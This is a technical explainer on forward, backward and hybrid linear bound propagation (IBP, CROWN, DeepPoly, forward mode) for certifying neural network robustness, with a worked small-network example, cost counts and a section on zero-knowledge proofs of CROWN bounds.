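# Forward, Backward and Hybrid Linear Bound Propagation for Neural Networks: Cost and Tightness

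## Why a bound on the output needs bounds on every hidden neuron

Linear bound propagation is a family of methods that prove limits on a neural network's output when its input varies within a given set. Its best-known use is in image classification. A classifier that labels a picture correctly may change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see, and a proof that no such alteration exists near the picture gives more assurance than a failed search for one. The methods enclose the network between two linear functions of the input, one below it and one above, because the extremes of a linear function are easy to compute. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, call the family linear relaxation based perturbation analysis and treat CROWN and DeepPoly as its representative algorithms. DeepPoly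 remains one of the most widely used tools of its kind, according to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025).

Checking inputs one at a time is infeasible. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images to check, as the DeepPoly paper, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), points out. Exact solvers exist, but the problem is NP-complete for the common ReLU networks. The CROWN paper, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), reports that the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Linear bounds are faster to compute and always true, but they are not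 exact and may be too loose to settle the question.

### The network, the perturbation set and the specification

These networks alternate affine layers and ReLUs. An affine layer multiplies its input vector h by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b, so z = Wh + b. A ReLU then applies max(0, z) to each entry, which sets negative entries to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The value a neuron receives before the ReLU is its pre-activation. The last layer is affine with no ReLU after it, and it produces the network's outputs, which for a classifier are one score per class.

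The perturbation set contains the inputs for which the bound must hold. It is usually a box, in which each pixel may differ from its original value by at most ε.

The specification is the statement to prove. For a classifier, it usually concerns a margin, which is the correct class's score minus another class's score. If a lower bound on every such margin is above zero, no input in the perturbation set changes the label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, write each margin as a row with 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other class. They merge these rows into the last weight matrix, so the margins become the outputs of a slightly altered network.

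Bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting is weaker than bounding their difference directly. In a small network that Singh and colleagues work through, one score lies in [1, 5.5] and the other in [0, 2], so from these intervals we can conclude only that the difference is at least −1. A direct bound on the difference gives [1, 4], which proves the property.

Researchers report the verified error, the share of test examples for which they could not prove robustness. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that this figure depends on the bounding method as well as on the network. A robust example may count as an error because the bound is too loose to prove its robustness.

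### Interval bounds and what they forget

The cheapest way to bound a network is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper number for each neuron from the input to the output. Suppose every entry of h lies between known limits l_h and u_h. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries set to zero. Then the limits on z = Wh + b are

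lower: W⁺ l_h + W⁻ u_h + b

upper: W⁺ u_h + W⁻ l_h + b

With a negative weight, a larger input makes a smaller contribution, so the upper bound multiplies W⁻ by the inputs' lower bounds. Since ReLU never decreases, a pre-activation between l and u gives an output between max(0, l) and max(0, u).

A small network shows how well this works. It is an adaptation of the one Singh and colleagues use to explain DeepPoly, and it is small enough to bound by hand. Both inputs, x1 and x2, range over [−1, 1], and the network computes:

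- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2)
- z3 = h1 + h2 − 1 and z4 = h1 − h2
- g1 = max(0, z3) and g2 = max(0, z4)
- y = g1 + g2

The task is to prove an upper bound on y. Proving a lower bound on a margin is the same task with the sign reversed. The original network has two outputs and no −1 in its second layer. Without the −1, z3 could never be negative and its ReLU would do nothing. Adding it lets z3 take either sign, so the quality of the bounds on z3 matters.

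The true maximum of y is 3. If h1 and h2 are both positive, their sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, which is also at most 2. So z3 and g1 are at most 1. Since h1 is at most 2 and h2 is at least 0, z4 and g2 are at most 2. Hence y is at most 3, and the input (1, 1) attains this value, with h1 = 2, h2 = 0, g1 = 1 and g2 = 2.

IBP arrives at 5:

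| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| z1, z2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h1, h2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| z3 = h1 + h2 − 1 | [−1, 3] | [−1, 1] |
| z4 = h1 − h2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| g1 | [0, 3] | [0, 1] |
| g2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y = g1 + g2 | [0, 5] | [0, 3] |

The entire excess comes from z3. IBP adds the largest possible h1 to the largest possible h2, but the two cannot both be 2 at once, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would both have to equal 2, which requires x1 = 2, outside the box. Each interval is correct on its own, but the intervals leave out the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give this neglect of correlations between neurons as one reason IBP bounds are so loose. In a deeper network, each layer starts from the inflated intervals of the previous layer.

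A linear function of x1 and x2 keeps the connection because the inputs stay in the formula as variables until the last step. Singh and colleagues show this on their original network, where intervals give an upper bound of 4 on h1 + h2, while linear bounds give 3 because the x2 terms of the two neurons cancel. The true maximum is 2, so linear bounds are also loose, and that looseness comes from the ReLUs.

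### Two straight lines around a ReLU

An affine layer applied to a linear function gives exactly another linear function. A ReLU has a kink at zero, so whether it needs approximation depends on the hidden-layer bounds l and u, the lower and upper limits on the neuron's pre-activation z. (Papers call them pre-activation or intermediate bounds.) If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. Both cases are linear and need no approximation.

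If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the method encloses the ReLU between two lines:

a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for some a between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over the interval, with height 0 at z = l and height u at z = u. The graph bends upwards, so it stays under that line in between. The lower line holds because a·z is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. Such a pair of lines is called a relaxation. In the CROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues define relaxations for any activation function and work them out for tanh, sigmoid and arctan as well.

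DeepPoly keeps one lower line for each unstable neuron, although 0 and z are both valid and together describe the ReLU more closely. Singh and colleagues explain that keeping both would produce too many bounds. A later neuron that adds up p unstable neurons with positive weights would have 2^p lower bounds, one for each combination of lines, and the number would grow again at the next layer. Keeping a single line avoids this growth but requires choosing a.

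CROWN and DeepPoly both set a = 1 when u is larger than |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. The earlier Fast-Lin method gave both lines the same slope. The CROWN paper reports certified distances up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, mainly because of the adaptive choice of a.

Minimizing the area of the relaxation at one neuron does not guarantee the tightest bound on the output. With a = 1, the lower line drops to l at the left end of the interval, below IBP's lower bound of zero. With a = 0, both lines stay between 0 and u, inside the IBP rectangle, and Xu and colleagues note that this choice makes the relaxation provably tighter than IBP. Lyu and colleagues also prove that CROWN is always tighter than IBP when it uses suitable lines. The example network uses a = 0 for every unstable ReLU, which keeps the arithmetic short. Because a is fixed, any difference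 between two bounds on y comes from how the methods propagate bounds.

### Why the hidden layers come first

The slope and height of the upper line depend directly on l and u. The lower line a·z is valid for any z, but l and u still determine whether the neuron needs a relaxation and, under the adaptive rule, the value of a.

For g1 in the example network, the IBP interval [−1, 3] for z3 gives the upper line 0.75(z3 + 1), while the true range [−1, 1] would give 0.5(z3 + 1). At z3 = 1, the largest value the neuron takes, the first line gives 1.5 and the second gives 1, which is exact. The true range also shrinks the area between the upper line and the zero line from 6 to 1. A loose bound on a hidden neuron therefore loosens every later bound that uses its upper line, however carefully the later steps are done. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*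 (2020) concludes that, because DeepPoly loses precision on a pure ReLU network only at unstable neurons, the key is to bound those neurons as precisely as possible and to determine on which side of zero most of them lie.

A bound that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, because it invalidates any proof that relies on it. Suppose a neuron has l = −1 and can reach 3, but we assume u = 1. The line 0.5(z + 1) has height 2 at z = 3, where the ReLU returns 3, so it is not an upper bound. Hidden-layer bounds therefore have to be proved, since estimates from a sample of inputs may not hold for every input.

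Turning a linear bound into a number, which Xu and colleagues call concretization, is the easy step. Over a box, a linear function c·x + d is largest when inputs with positive coefficients are at their upper ends and inputs with negative coefficients are at their lower ends. If the box has centre x0 and extends ε each way along every axis, the maximum is c·x0 + ε(|c1| + |c2| + …) + d, and the minimum replaces ε with −ε. For h1 in the example network, the upper line is 0.5·z1 + 1 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, and its maximum over the box is 0 + 1·(0.5 + 0.5) + 1 = 2.

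The bounds must therefore be computed layer by layer, starting from the input. The first layer's pre-activations are linear in the input, so concretization gives their exact range over a box without any relaxation. Those ranges determine the lines that bound the first ReLUs. These lines let us bound the second layer, whose bounds determine the next set of lines. As Lyu and colleagues explain, bounding layer k requires bounds on all k − 1 layers before it. Even a method that works backwards from the output needs l and u for every hidden neuron it passes through.

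The bounds need not all come from the same method. Those on hidden layers can come from intervals, from linear bounds carried forward from the input (forward mode), or from a separate pass back to the input for every hidden layer (full backward). This choice affects both how tight the output bound is and how much computation it takes. Hidden neurons far outnumber outputs in most networks, so bounding them usually takes most of the computation.

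### Units of cost

Six symbols are enough to state that price:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example network |
|---|---|---|
| D_x | number of perturbed inputs | 2 |
| D_y | number of outputs to bound | 1 |
| N | number of neurons that need bounds, hidden and output | 5 |
| L | number of weight layers | 3 |
| n | number of neurons per layer | 2 |
| r | cost of one ordinary evaluation of the network | 10 multiplications |

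For a fully connected network, r grows as L·n², because each of the L weight matrices has about n² entries. N is about (L − 1)·n + D_y. An MNIST classifier in which every pixel may vary has D_x = 784 and D_y = 10, but N includes every hidden neuron and can reach many thousands.

The complexity of IBP is about 2r, because it computes two numbers for each neuron where an ordinary evaluation computes one. It doesn't depend on D_x or D_y. Linear bounds also have coefficients, which form a matrix for each layer. If the matrix relates the outputs to that layer, it has one row for each output, which multiplies the time and memory by D_y. If it relates that layer to the inputs, it has one column for each perturbed input, which multiplies them by D_x.

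## Full backward propagation (CROWN) and its quadratic cost in depth

Full backward propagation bounds output and hidden neurons in the same way. We write the target neuron as a linear function of the previous layer, then rewrite it in terms of earlier layers, one at a time, until only the input remains. CROWN and DeepPoly use this method. A pass for ten outputs takes little compute, but every hidden layer also needs its own pass.

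### One pass from the output back to the input

Suppose we already have l and u for every hidden neuron, and therefore two lines around every ReLU:

a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ s·z + t, where s = u/(u − l) and t = −s·l

The right-hand side is the upper line from the previous section, with its slope and constant written separately. Stable neurons fit the same formulas, with t = 0 and both slopes equal to 1 if l ≥ 0 or 0 if u ≤ 0.

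Let W_k and b_k be the weights and constants of layer k, counted from the input. To bound the outputs y from above, the pass updates a coefficient matrix A, which has one row per output, and a vector of constants d. It starts from the last layer:

A = W_L and d = b_L

At this point, y = A·h + d holds exactly, where h is the output vector of the last hidden ReLU layer. The backward pass then alternates between two steps.

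The ReLU step replaces h with the pre-activations z. The entry A_ji is the coefficient of neuron i in the bound on output j. If it is positive, a larger h_i makes y_j larger, so an upper bound on y_j needs the upper line of neuron i. If it is negative, the bound needs the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. The update is

d_j → d_j + the sum of A_ji·t_i over all i with A_ji ≥ 0

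A_ji → A_ji·s_i if A_ji ≥ 0, and A_ji·a_i if A_ji < 0

and the bound now reads y ≤ A·z + d.

The affine step replaces z with W_k·h + b_k, where h stands for the values one layer further back. This substitution is exact:

d → d + A·b_k

A → A·W_k

The bound again has the form y ≤ A·h + d, but h is now one layer closer to the input. After the step with W_1, h is the input x itself, and the bound can be concretized. A lower bound instead uses the lower line for positive coefficients and the upper line for negative ones.

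Zhang and colleagues prove that the recursion gives valid bounds for any activation function that can be bounded by one line below and one above. Because those lines may have different slopes, the upper and lower bounds on a target generally need separate coefficient matrices. In Fast-Lin, where both lines have the same slope, one matrix is enough for both bounds.

Each affine step multiplies a matrix of D_y rows by a weight matrix, which takes D_y·n² multiplications in a layer of width n. A whole pass therefore takes about D_y·r operations, as many as D_y ordinary evaluations. Xu and colleagues compare the procedure to backpropagation, which also runs from the output to the input and also takes little computation when there are few outputs.

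They extend the pass to networks that branch. In a residual network, for example, one layer may feed two later layers, and each sends back its own coefficient matrix. Their algorithm adds these matrices, counts the later layers whose matrices are still missing, and processes the layer only when that count reaches zero. It waits because the sign of the total coefficient decides which line to use, and a partial sum may have a different sign.

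### The example network

In the example network, the first-layer pre-activations z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2], so each of their ReLUs has the upper line 0.5·z + 1. Under the rule a = 0, the lower line is 0.

The second layer needs a pass before we can bound y. For z3 = h1 + h2 − 1, both coefficients are positive, so both neurons take their upper lines:

z3 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2

The x2 terms cancel. The lower lines give z3 ≥ −1, so z3 lies in [−1, 2]. IBP gave an upper bound of 3, and the true maximum is 1. For z4 = h1 − h2, the coefficient of h2 is negative, so the upper bound uses the zero line for h2 and gives z4 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 ≤ 2. The same method gives a lower bound of −2. These bounds match IBP's, which were already exact for z4.

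These ranges give the second layer's ReLUs the upper bounds g1 ≤ (2/3)(z3 + 1) and g2 ≤ 0.5·z4 + 1. The output pass then runs as follows.

| After | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| the output weights | g1 + g2 |
| the second layer's ReLUs | (2/3)·z3 + (1/2)·z4 + 5/3 |
| the second layer's weights | (7/6)·h1 + (1/6)·h2 + 1 |
| the first layer's ReLUs | (7/12)·z1 + (1/12)·z2 + 7/3 |
| the first layer's weights | (2/3)·x1 + (1/2)·x2 + 7/3 |
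| concretization | 2/3 + 1/2 + 7/3 = 3.5 |

So y is at most 3.5, against 5 from IBP and a true maximum of 3.

In the third line, h2 raises z3 and lowers z4, so its coefficient is +2/3 through z3 and −1/2 through z4. The backward pass sums these to 1/6 before it chooses a line for h2. If we had relaxed the two occurrences separately, the +2/3 would have taken the upper line and the −1/2 the zero line. The zero line contributes nothing, so h2 would have added a constant of 2/3 to the bound instead of 1/6. Much of backward mode's tightness comes from choosing each neuron's line only after computing its total effect on the target.

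The remaining gap of 0.5 comes from the lines themselves. At the input (1, 1), where the true value is 3, the line for g1 gives 4/3 although g1 is 1, which adds 1/3 to the gap. The line for h2 gives 1 although h2 is 0, and its coefficient of 1/6 means this adds the other 1/6. The lines for h1 and g2 are exact there. A tighter upper limit on z3 would reduce the error from g1.

### One pass for every hidden layer

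To get l and u for layer k, we treat its pre-activations as the outputs and run the same pass from there. The coefficient matrix starts as W_k, which has one row for each of the layer's n neurons, and is multiplied by W_(k−1), then W_(k−2), and so on down to W_1, for a total of k − 1 matrix products.

Take a fully connected network in which the input and every hidden layer have n entries. The hidden layers are numbers 1 to L − 1, so the products add up to

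0 + 1 + 2 + … + (L − 2) = (L − 1)(L − 2)/2

Each backward step multiplies two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³ scalar multiplications by the standard method. The number of these steps grows as L², so the total grows as L²n³. The output pass adds L − 1 steps, but its coefficient matrix has only D_y rows.

For ten weight layers of width 1,000 and ten outputs, counting one side of the bounds only, the arithmetic is

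| Passes for | Matrix products | Multiplications in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the nine hidden layers | 36 | 10^9 | 3.6×10^10 |
| the ten outputs | 9 | 10^7 | 9×10^7 |

Bounding the hidden layers takes 400 times as much work as bounding the outputs. In practice the ratio is closer to 800, because each hidden neuron needs both an upper and a lower bound, while a robustness proof needs only a lower bound on each margin. Doubling the depth to 20 layers raises the number of hidden-layer products from 36 to 171, almost fivefold, while evaluating the network normally takes only about twice as long. Doubling the width multiplies the work of computing the bounds by eight.

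Published complexity estimates for this method agree. Zhang and colleagues give O(m²n³) for m layers, assuming the network has n outputs, so that the output pass takes as long as the pass for the last hidden layer. In Xu and colleagues' notation, a backward pass for K outputs takes O(Kr) time, so bounding all N neurons that need bounds takes O(Nr). With N about L·n and r about L·n², this is also L²n³. In the worked case, N is 9,010 and r is about 9 million, so N·r is about 8.1×10^10. The exact count is a little under half of that because a pass from a hidden layer crosses only the layers below it.

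Lyu and colleagues give the complexity as O(m²), which looks much lower because it counts only layers. The ten-layer case takes 36 + 9 = 45 steps from one layer to the one before, and that number grows with the square of the depth. Each step still contains a matrix product, so we have to include the width before comparing O(m²) with O(Nr).

In their timings on one GPU, CROWN took 0.25 seconds per image on an MNIST classifier and IBP took 0.006 seconds, so CROWN was about 40 times slower. On a larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10, CROWN took about half an hour per image and had to run on a CPU, because the coefficient matrices did not fit in the GPU's memory.

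A neuron needs no backward pass of its own if a faster bound has already shown it to be stable, and later verifiers skip these passes to avoid some of this work.

### CROWN, DeepPoly and the first run times

According to Xu and colleagues, several research groups developed algorithms of this kind independently, some by working directly with linear bounds and others through the dual of a linear program. Fast-Lin and CROWN, both from 2018, took the direct approach. Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019 and described the same substitution in the language of abstract interpretation, a theory for proving properties of computer programs. Xu and colleagues judge that CROWN and DeepPoly give the tightest bounds among efficient methods that relax one neuron at a time.

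The first run times reported for CROWN cover more than one bound computation. Zhang and colleagues wanted the largest distance ε at which they could still certify an image. ε appears as a linear term in the final formula, but the hidden-layer bounds also depend on ε, and so do the lines and all the coefficient matrices. No direct formula gives the largest ε, so they used a binary search. For each trial ε, they computed all the bounds from the first layer to the last, then raised ε if the proof succeeded and lowered it if it failed. Each trial repeated the whole quadratic computation.

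They ran the search on a single thread of a 2.0 GHz server processor. The times below are averages per image, and the ranges cover three distance measures.

| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 1.5–1.8 s | 3.5–3.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 9–13 s | 17–22 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | | 49–72 s |

Zhang and colleagues say that CROWN takes less than twice as long as Fast-Lin, but their own results give ratios from 1.7 to 2.3. This is roughly what we would expect if CROWN has to carry two coefficient matrices and Fast-Lin only one. Their largest network has over 10,000 neurons.

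We can also compare the derived count with these times. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the last product in each pass is larger than the others. When the count includes this larger product, the hidden layers of the six-layer network need about 3.8 times as many multiplications as those of the seven-layer network. The measured times differ by a factor of 3.0 to 3.3. This is fair agreement, given that the count includes only matrix products and the binary search may have taken a different number of trials on the two networks.

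On networks small enough for the exact solver Reluplex to finish, CROWN was orders of magnitude faster than both Reluplex and a method that solves a linear program for every neuron.

### Proving the bounds without showing the weights

The quadratic growth in computation becomes a bigger problem when the person who wants the guarantee is not allowed to see the network. For example, a hospital that trained a model on patient records might have to show an auditor that small changes to the reported symptoms do not change the predicted risk. The auditor would need the weights to run CROWN, but those may leak information about the patients. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) applies such proofs to CROWN bounds in a system named PANDA.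 The input, ε, the architecture and the claimed bound are public, while the weights stay hidden.

Any computation inside such a proof takes far more resources than the same computation outside it, so the choice of bounding method matters a great deal. CROWN's complexity, L²n³, is polynomial. FairProof, an earlier system, goes through the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, and their number grows exponentially. When Zhong and colleagues tried FairProof on an MNIST network with two weight layers and 20 hidden neurons, four of five proofs ran for more than an hour and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 GiB.

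They keep most of the computation out of the proof. The model's owner first runs CROWN as usual and records the coefficient matrices at each step of each backward pass, the lines, and the resulting l and u. The owner then commits to this record cryptographically, which fixes it without disclosing it, and proves that its entries are consistent with each other. For an affine step, for example, the owner shows that the new matrix equals the old one times W_k.

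Activation functions need a separate argument, because an upper line must stay above the function at infinitely many points. For a ReLU, it is enough to show that the upper line meets the function at l and u, and that the lower line passes through zero with a slope of 0 or 1. Sigmoid and tanh are harder, and the owner finds their lines beforehand with CROWN's iterative search. The proof then checks an upper line at four points: the two ends of the interval and the two places where the curve has the same slope as the line. These are enough because the gap between the line and the curve can be smallest only at one of them.

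The two equal-slope points may fall outside [l, u], where the line need not hold. Disclosing whether they do would leak information about l and u, and so about the weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore replace the case distinction with a single set of inequalities that the proof can check whether or not the points lie in [l, u]. They show that any line satisfying the inequalities is valid and that the lines CROWN selects always satisfy them.

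These are their timings for MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, on one processor core:

| Network | CROWN alone | Proving | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weight layers, ReLU | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 weight layers, ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| 4 weight layers, tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

The four-layer networks have 2.9 million parameters, while FairProof handles networks with about a hundred. On the four-layer ReLU network, the proof takes about 500 times as long as running CROWN.

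Matrix products dominate the operation count for plain CROWN but account for little of the proving time. For the three-layer ReLU network, proving took 107 seconds on average, of which matrix products took 8.5 seconds and lookups took 66. A lookup shows that a hidden number appears in a public table, and the proof needs one wherever an operation is not plain arithmetic. Such operations include separating the positive coefficients from the negative ones, which every ReLU step requires, and rounding, which is needed because the cryptography works with integers and the system has to rescale its numbers after multiplying them.

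The number of lookups should grow with the number of entries in the coefficient matrices, about L²n², which is a factor of n below the number of multiplications but still quadratic in depth. With four weight layers instead of three, the number of hidden-layer matrices to be split rises from three to six on each side, and proving took 2.2 times as long. Zhong and colleagues give the same L²n³ order of growth for their own system as for CROWN.

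The published code for these proofs uses variants of the cryptographic protocols that do not hide the weights, so Zhong and colleagues warn against using it to protect a confidential model. They expect the hiding variants to add only a small constant factor to the proving time.

The other limit is rounding. PANDA proves that the integer version of the computation satisfies its constraints, which does not quite prove that the original network is robust. In the tests, it certified every claim that CROWN certified, and its bounds differed from CROWN's by 0.01% on the four-layer ReLU network and by 6.3% on the tanh one. These tests do not establish soundness, which requires the bounds to hold in every case. According to the PANDA paper, a concurrent system, Azkaban, rigorously bounds the rounding error using interval arithmetic on top of a different bounding method. The paper suggests that PANDA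 could adopt the same technique.

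## Forward propagation from the input

Forward mode computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron, each a linear function of the input. It derives each layer's bounds from those of the previous layer, so one sweep from input to output bounds the whole network. A backward pass has to restart at every hidden layer because its coefficient matrix describes a single target. The forward sweep takes little computation when few inputs vary, but its bounds are looser than those of full backward propagation.

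### The recursion

Suppose the pre-activations z of some layer satisfy, for every x in the perturbation set,

P·x + p ≤ z ≤ Q·x + q

The coefficient matrices P and Q have one row per neuron and one column per perturbed input. For the first layer, P = Q = W_1 and p = q = b_1, so both bounds are exact.

We first concretize the two functions, which gives l and u for each neuron and therefore its lines, with slope a below and slope s and constant t above. The ReLU step then turns bounds on z into bounds on h = max(0, z) by scaling each row:

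row i of Q → s_i · (row i of Q), and q_i → s_i·q_i + t_i

row i of P → a_i · (row i of P), and p_i → a_i·p_i

The affine step with the next layer's W and b splits the weights by sign, as IBP does:

new Q = W⁺Q + W⁻P, and new q = W⁺q + W⁻p + b

new P = W⁺P + W⁻Q, and new p = W⁺p + W⁻q + b

These are IBP's formulas with linear functions in place of numbers. After the step with W_L, we concretize once more to bound the outputs.

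Xu and colleagues write the ReLU step in a form that also covers lines with negative slopes, for which the upper and lower functions swap. Branching networks are easier to handle in the forward direction because a layer needs only the functions of the layers that feed it, whereas the backward algorithm has to wait for missing coefficient matrices.

Xu and colleagues put these rules into auto_LiRPA, an open-source library for PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. The user supplies an ordinary PyTorch model, and the library applies the right rule to each operation in it, so nobody has to derive the bounds for a new architecture by hand. When Xu and colleagues compared eight implementations of linear bounds in 2020, they credited only their own with a forward mode. According to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, the library now offers these methods:

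| Method | Hidden-layer bounds | Output bounds |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | intervals | intervals |
| CROWN-IBP | intervals | backward |
| CROWN | backward | backward |
| alpha-CROWN | backward, with optimized lines | backward, with optimized lines |
| Forward | forward | forward |
| Forward+Backward | forward | backward |
| forward-optimized | forward, with optimized lines | forward, with optimized lines |
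| dynamic-forward | forward, with extra input variables | forward, with extra input variables |
| dynamic-forward+backward | forward, with extra input variables | backward |

Other libraries also have a forward mode. One is Decomon, which does similar work for Keras models. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) uses it in a method for explaining a network's predictions. The paper's overview of the field counts IBP as the simplest forward method.

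### Linear Bound Propagation as a backward pass of one layer

Lyu and colleagues derived the same recursion by shortening CROWN's backward pass. When the pass for layer k begins, earlier passes have already bounded every earlier layer by linear functions of x. The pass can therefore stop at any of those layers and substitute its functions, instead of continuing to the input. Lyu and colleagues concentrate on stopping after one layer and call the result Linear Bound Propagation (LBP).

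Their Theorem 1 gives the formula. Suppose P·x + p and Q·x + q bound the pre-activations of layer k − 1, and both lines around every activation function have non-negative slopes. Then the lower function of layer k has the coefficients

(W⁺ with column i scaled by a_i)·P + (W⁻ with column i scaled by s_i)·Q

The constants follow the same pattern, with W⁻t and b added. The upper function exchanges the roles of W⁺ and W⁻.

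LBP scales the columns of W by the slopes, while forward mode scales the rows of P and Q. The products are the same, and the *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* prove that the two methods coincide when the slopes are non-negative. Under this condition, the sign of a weight alone determines which of the two bounding lines applies. With a negative slope, the choice would depend on the sign of the weight times the slope. Lyu and colleagues note that the theorem holds without the condition, which only keeps the formulas short. ReLU always meets the condition because its bounding lines have slopes between 0 and 1.

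The name invites confusion. In *Verified SHAP* (2026), for instance, "linear bound propagation" means the pass from the outputs to the inputs.

### The cost depends on the number of inputs

Each affine step multiplies a weight matrix with n² entries by a matrix with D_x columns, which takes D_x·n² multiplications. The ReLU steps only rescale rows, so they add little. Over all layers, the total is about D_x·r operations, where r is the number of operations in one ordinary evaluation of the network. This total grows linearly with depth, whereas the number of operations in full backward propagation grows with the square of the depth.

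Only the current layer's matrices have to stay in memory, so peak memory grows with D_x times the width of the widest layer. Large images still need a lot of memory. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and a convolutional layer with 64 channels at that resolution has 65,536 neurons. One coefficient matrix then has 201 million entries, or 0.8 GB in single precision, and each image needs two. CROWN's memory grows with the product of the widths of two layers, so two layers of this size would need a 17 GB matrix.

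D_x is the number of inputs that vary, because Xu and colleagues treat all others as constants. If an attacker can change only a patch of 25 pixels in an MNIST image, D_x is 25 instead of 784, and forward mode does about 1/31 of the work.

Automatic differentiation involves a similar choice of direction. The derivative of a ReLU network with respect to its input is a product of the weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones between consecutive ones for the ReLUs. Forward-mode differentiation multiplies these matrices starting at the input end and carries a matrix with D_x columns. Reverse mode, or backpropagation, starts at the output end and carries a matrix with D_y rows. Training uses reverse mode because the loss is a single number and there are millions of parameters.

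The direction of bound propagation affects the bound as well as the cost. The choice between a neuron's upper and lower line depends on the sign of a coefficient, and the coefficient we have when we make that choice depends on the direction. For derivatives, the direction changes only the cost, because matrix multiplication gives the same product however we group the factors.

A backward pass for the output takes D_y·r operations, but this excludes computing the hidden-layer bounds it needs, so comparing D_x with D_y is also not enough to find the faster method. Forward mode computes those bounds itself, so its speed relative to full backward mode depends on how D_x compares with N, the total number of neurons that need bounds. Xu and colleagues suggest that forward mode could suit generative models, where a few inputs control a large output such as an image, but leave this to future work.

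### Two networks, counted

In this example, all 1,000 inputs vary in the earlier network with ten weight layers of width 1,000 and ten outputs. The first layer needs no matrix product because its coefficients are W_1. Hidden layers 2 to 9 each need one matrix product with 10^9 multiplications, and the output layer needs one with 10^7.

The other network comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft, such as the distance and the two speeds, and it scores five manoeuvres. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, 300 in total, and the exact solver Reluplex can take hours on a network of this size. In forward mode, hidden layers 2 to 6 require 50·50·5 = 12,500 multiplications each and the output layer requires 5·50·5 = 1,250, for a total of 63,750.

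| Multiplications, one side of the bounds | Ten layers of width 1,000 | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| One backward pass for the output | 9×10^7 | 63,750 |
| Forward mode, whole network | 8×10^9 | 63,750 |
| Full backward | 3.6×10^10 | 1,376,250 |

On the wide network, forward mode takes 8 large products and full backward takes 36, which is 4.5 times as many. With as many inputs as neurons per layer, this ratio is (L − 1)/2 for L layers, or 9.5 at 20 layers. A backward pass for the ten outputs alone takes 1/89 as much computation as forward mode, so it is attractive to get the hidden-layer bounds some other way.

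On ACAS Xu, forward mode takes exactly as much work as one backward pass for the output, because the network has five inputs and five outputs and all its hidden layers have the same width. Full backward propagation takes about 22 times as much. Most of its work goes into matrices with 50 rows, one per neuron in a hidden layer, even though only five inputs can vary.

### The lines come before the cancellation

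The example network shows the tightness that forward mode loses. The lower line of every unstable ReLU is again zero, so we can trace the upper functions row by row in the table.

| Layer | Upper functions of the input |
|---|---|
| first ReLUs | h1 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 and h2 ≤ 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 |
| second weights | z3 ≤ x1 + 1 and z4 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 |
| second ReLUs | g1 ≤ (2/3)·x1 + 4/3 and g2 ≤ (1/4)·x1 + (1/4)·x2 + 3/2 |
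| output | y ≤ (11/12)·x1 + (1/4)·x2 + 17/6 |
| concretization | y ≤ 11/12 + 1/4 + 17/6 = 4 |

Forward mode proves y ≤ 4. Full backward gave 3.5, IBP gave 5, and the true maximum is 3.

The hidden-layer bounds are the same as in full backward propagation, [−1, 2] for z3 and [−2, 2] for z4. Only one ReLU layer lies between the input and these neurons, so a one-layer backward pass loses no tightness. Both methods therefore use the same lines everywhere, and the difference of 0.5 comes entirely from the order of the steps.

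The difference from the backward bound arises at h2. Forward mode replaces h2 by its upper line in the function for z3 and by zero in the function for z4. Both functions then contain only x1 and x2, so forward mode can no longer use the fact that h2 has the same value in both. At the input (1, 1), h2 therefore adds 2/3 to the bound, whereas it adds only 1/6 in the backward pass, which combines the two coefficients of h2 before replacing it.

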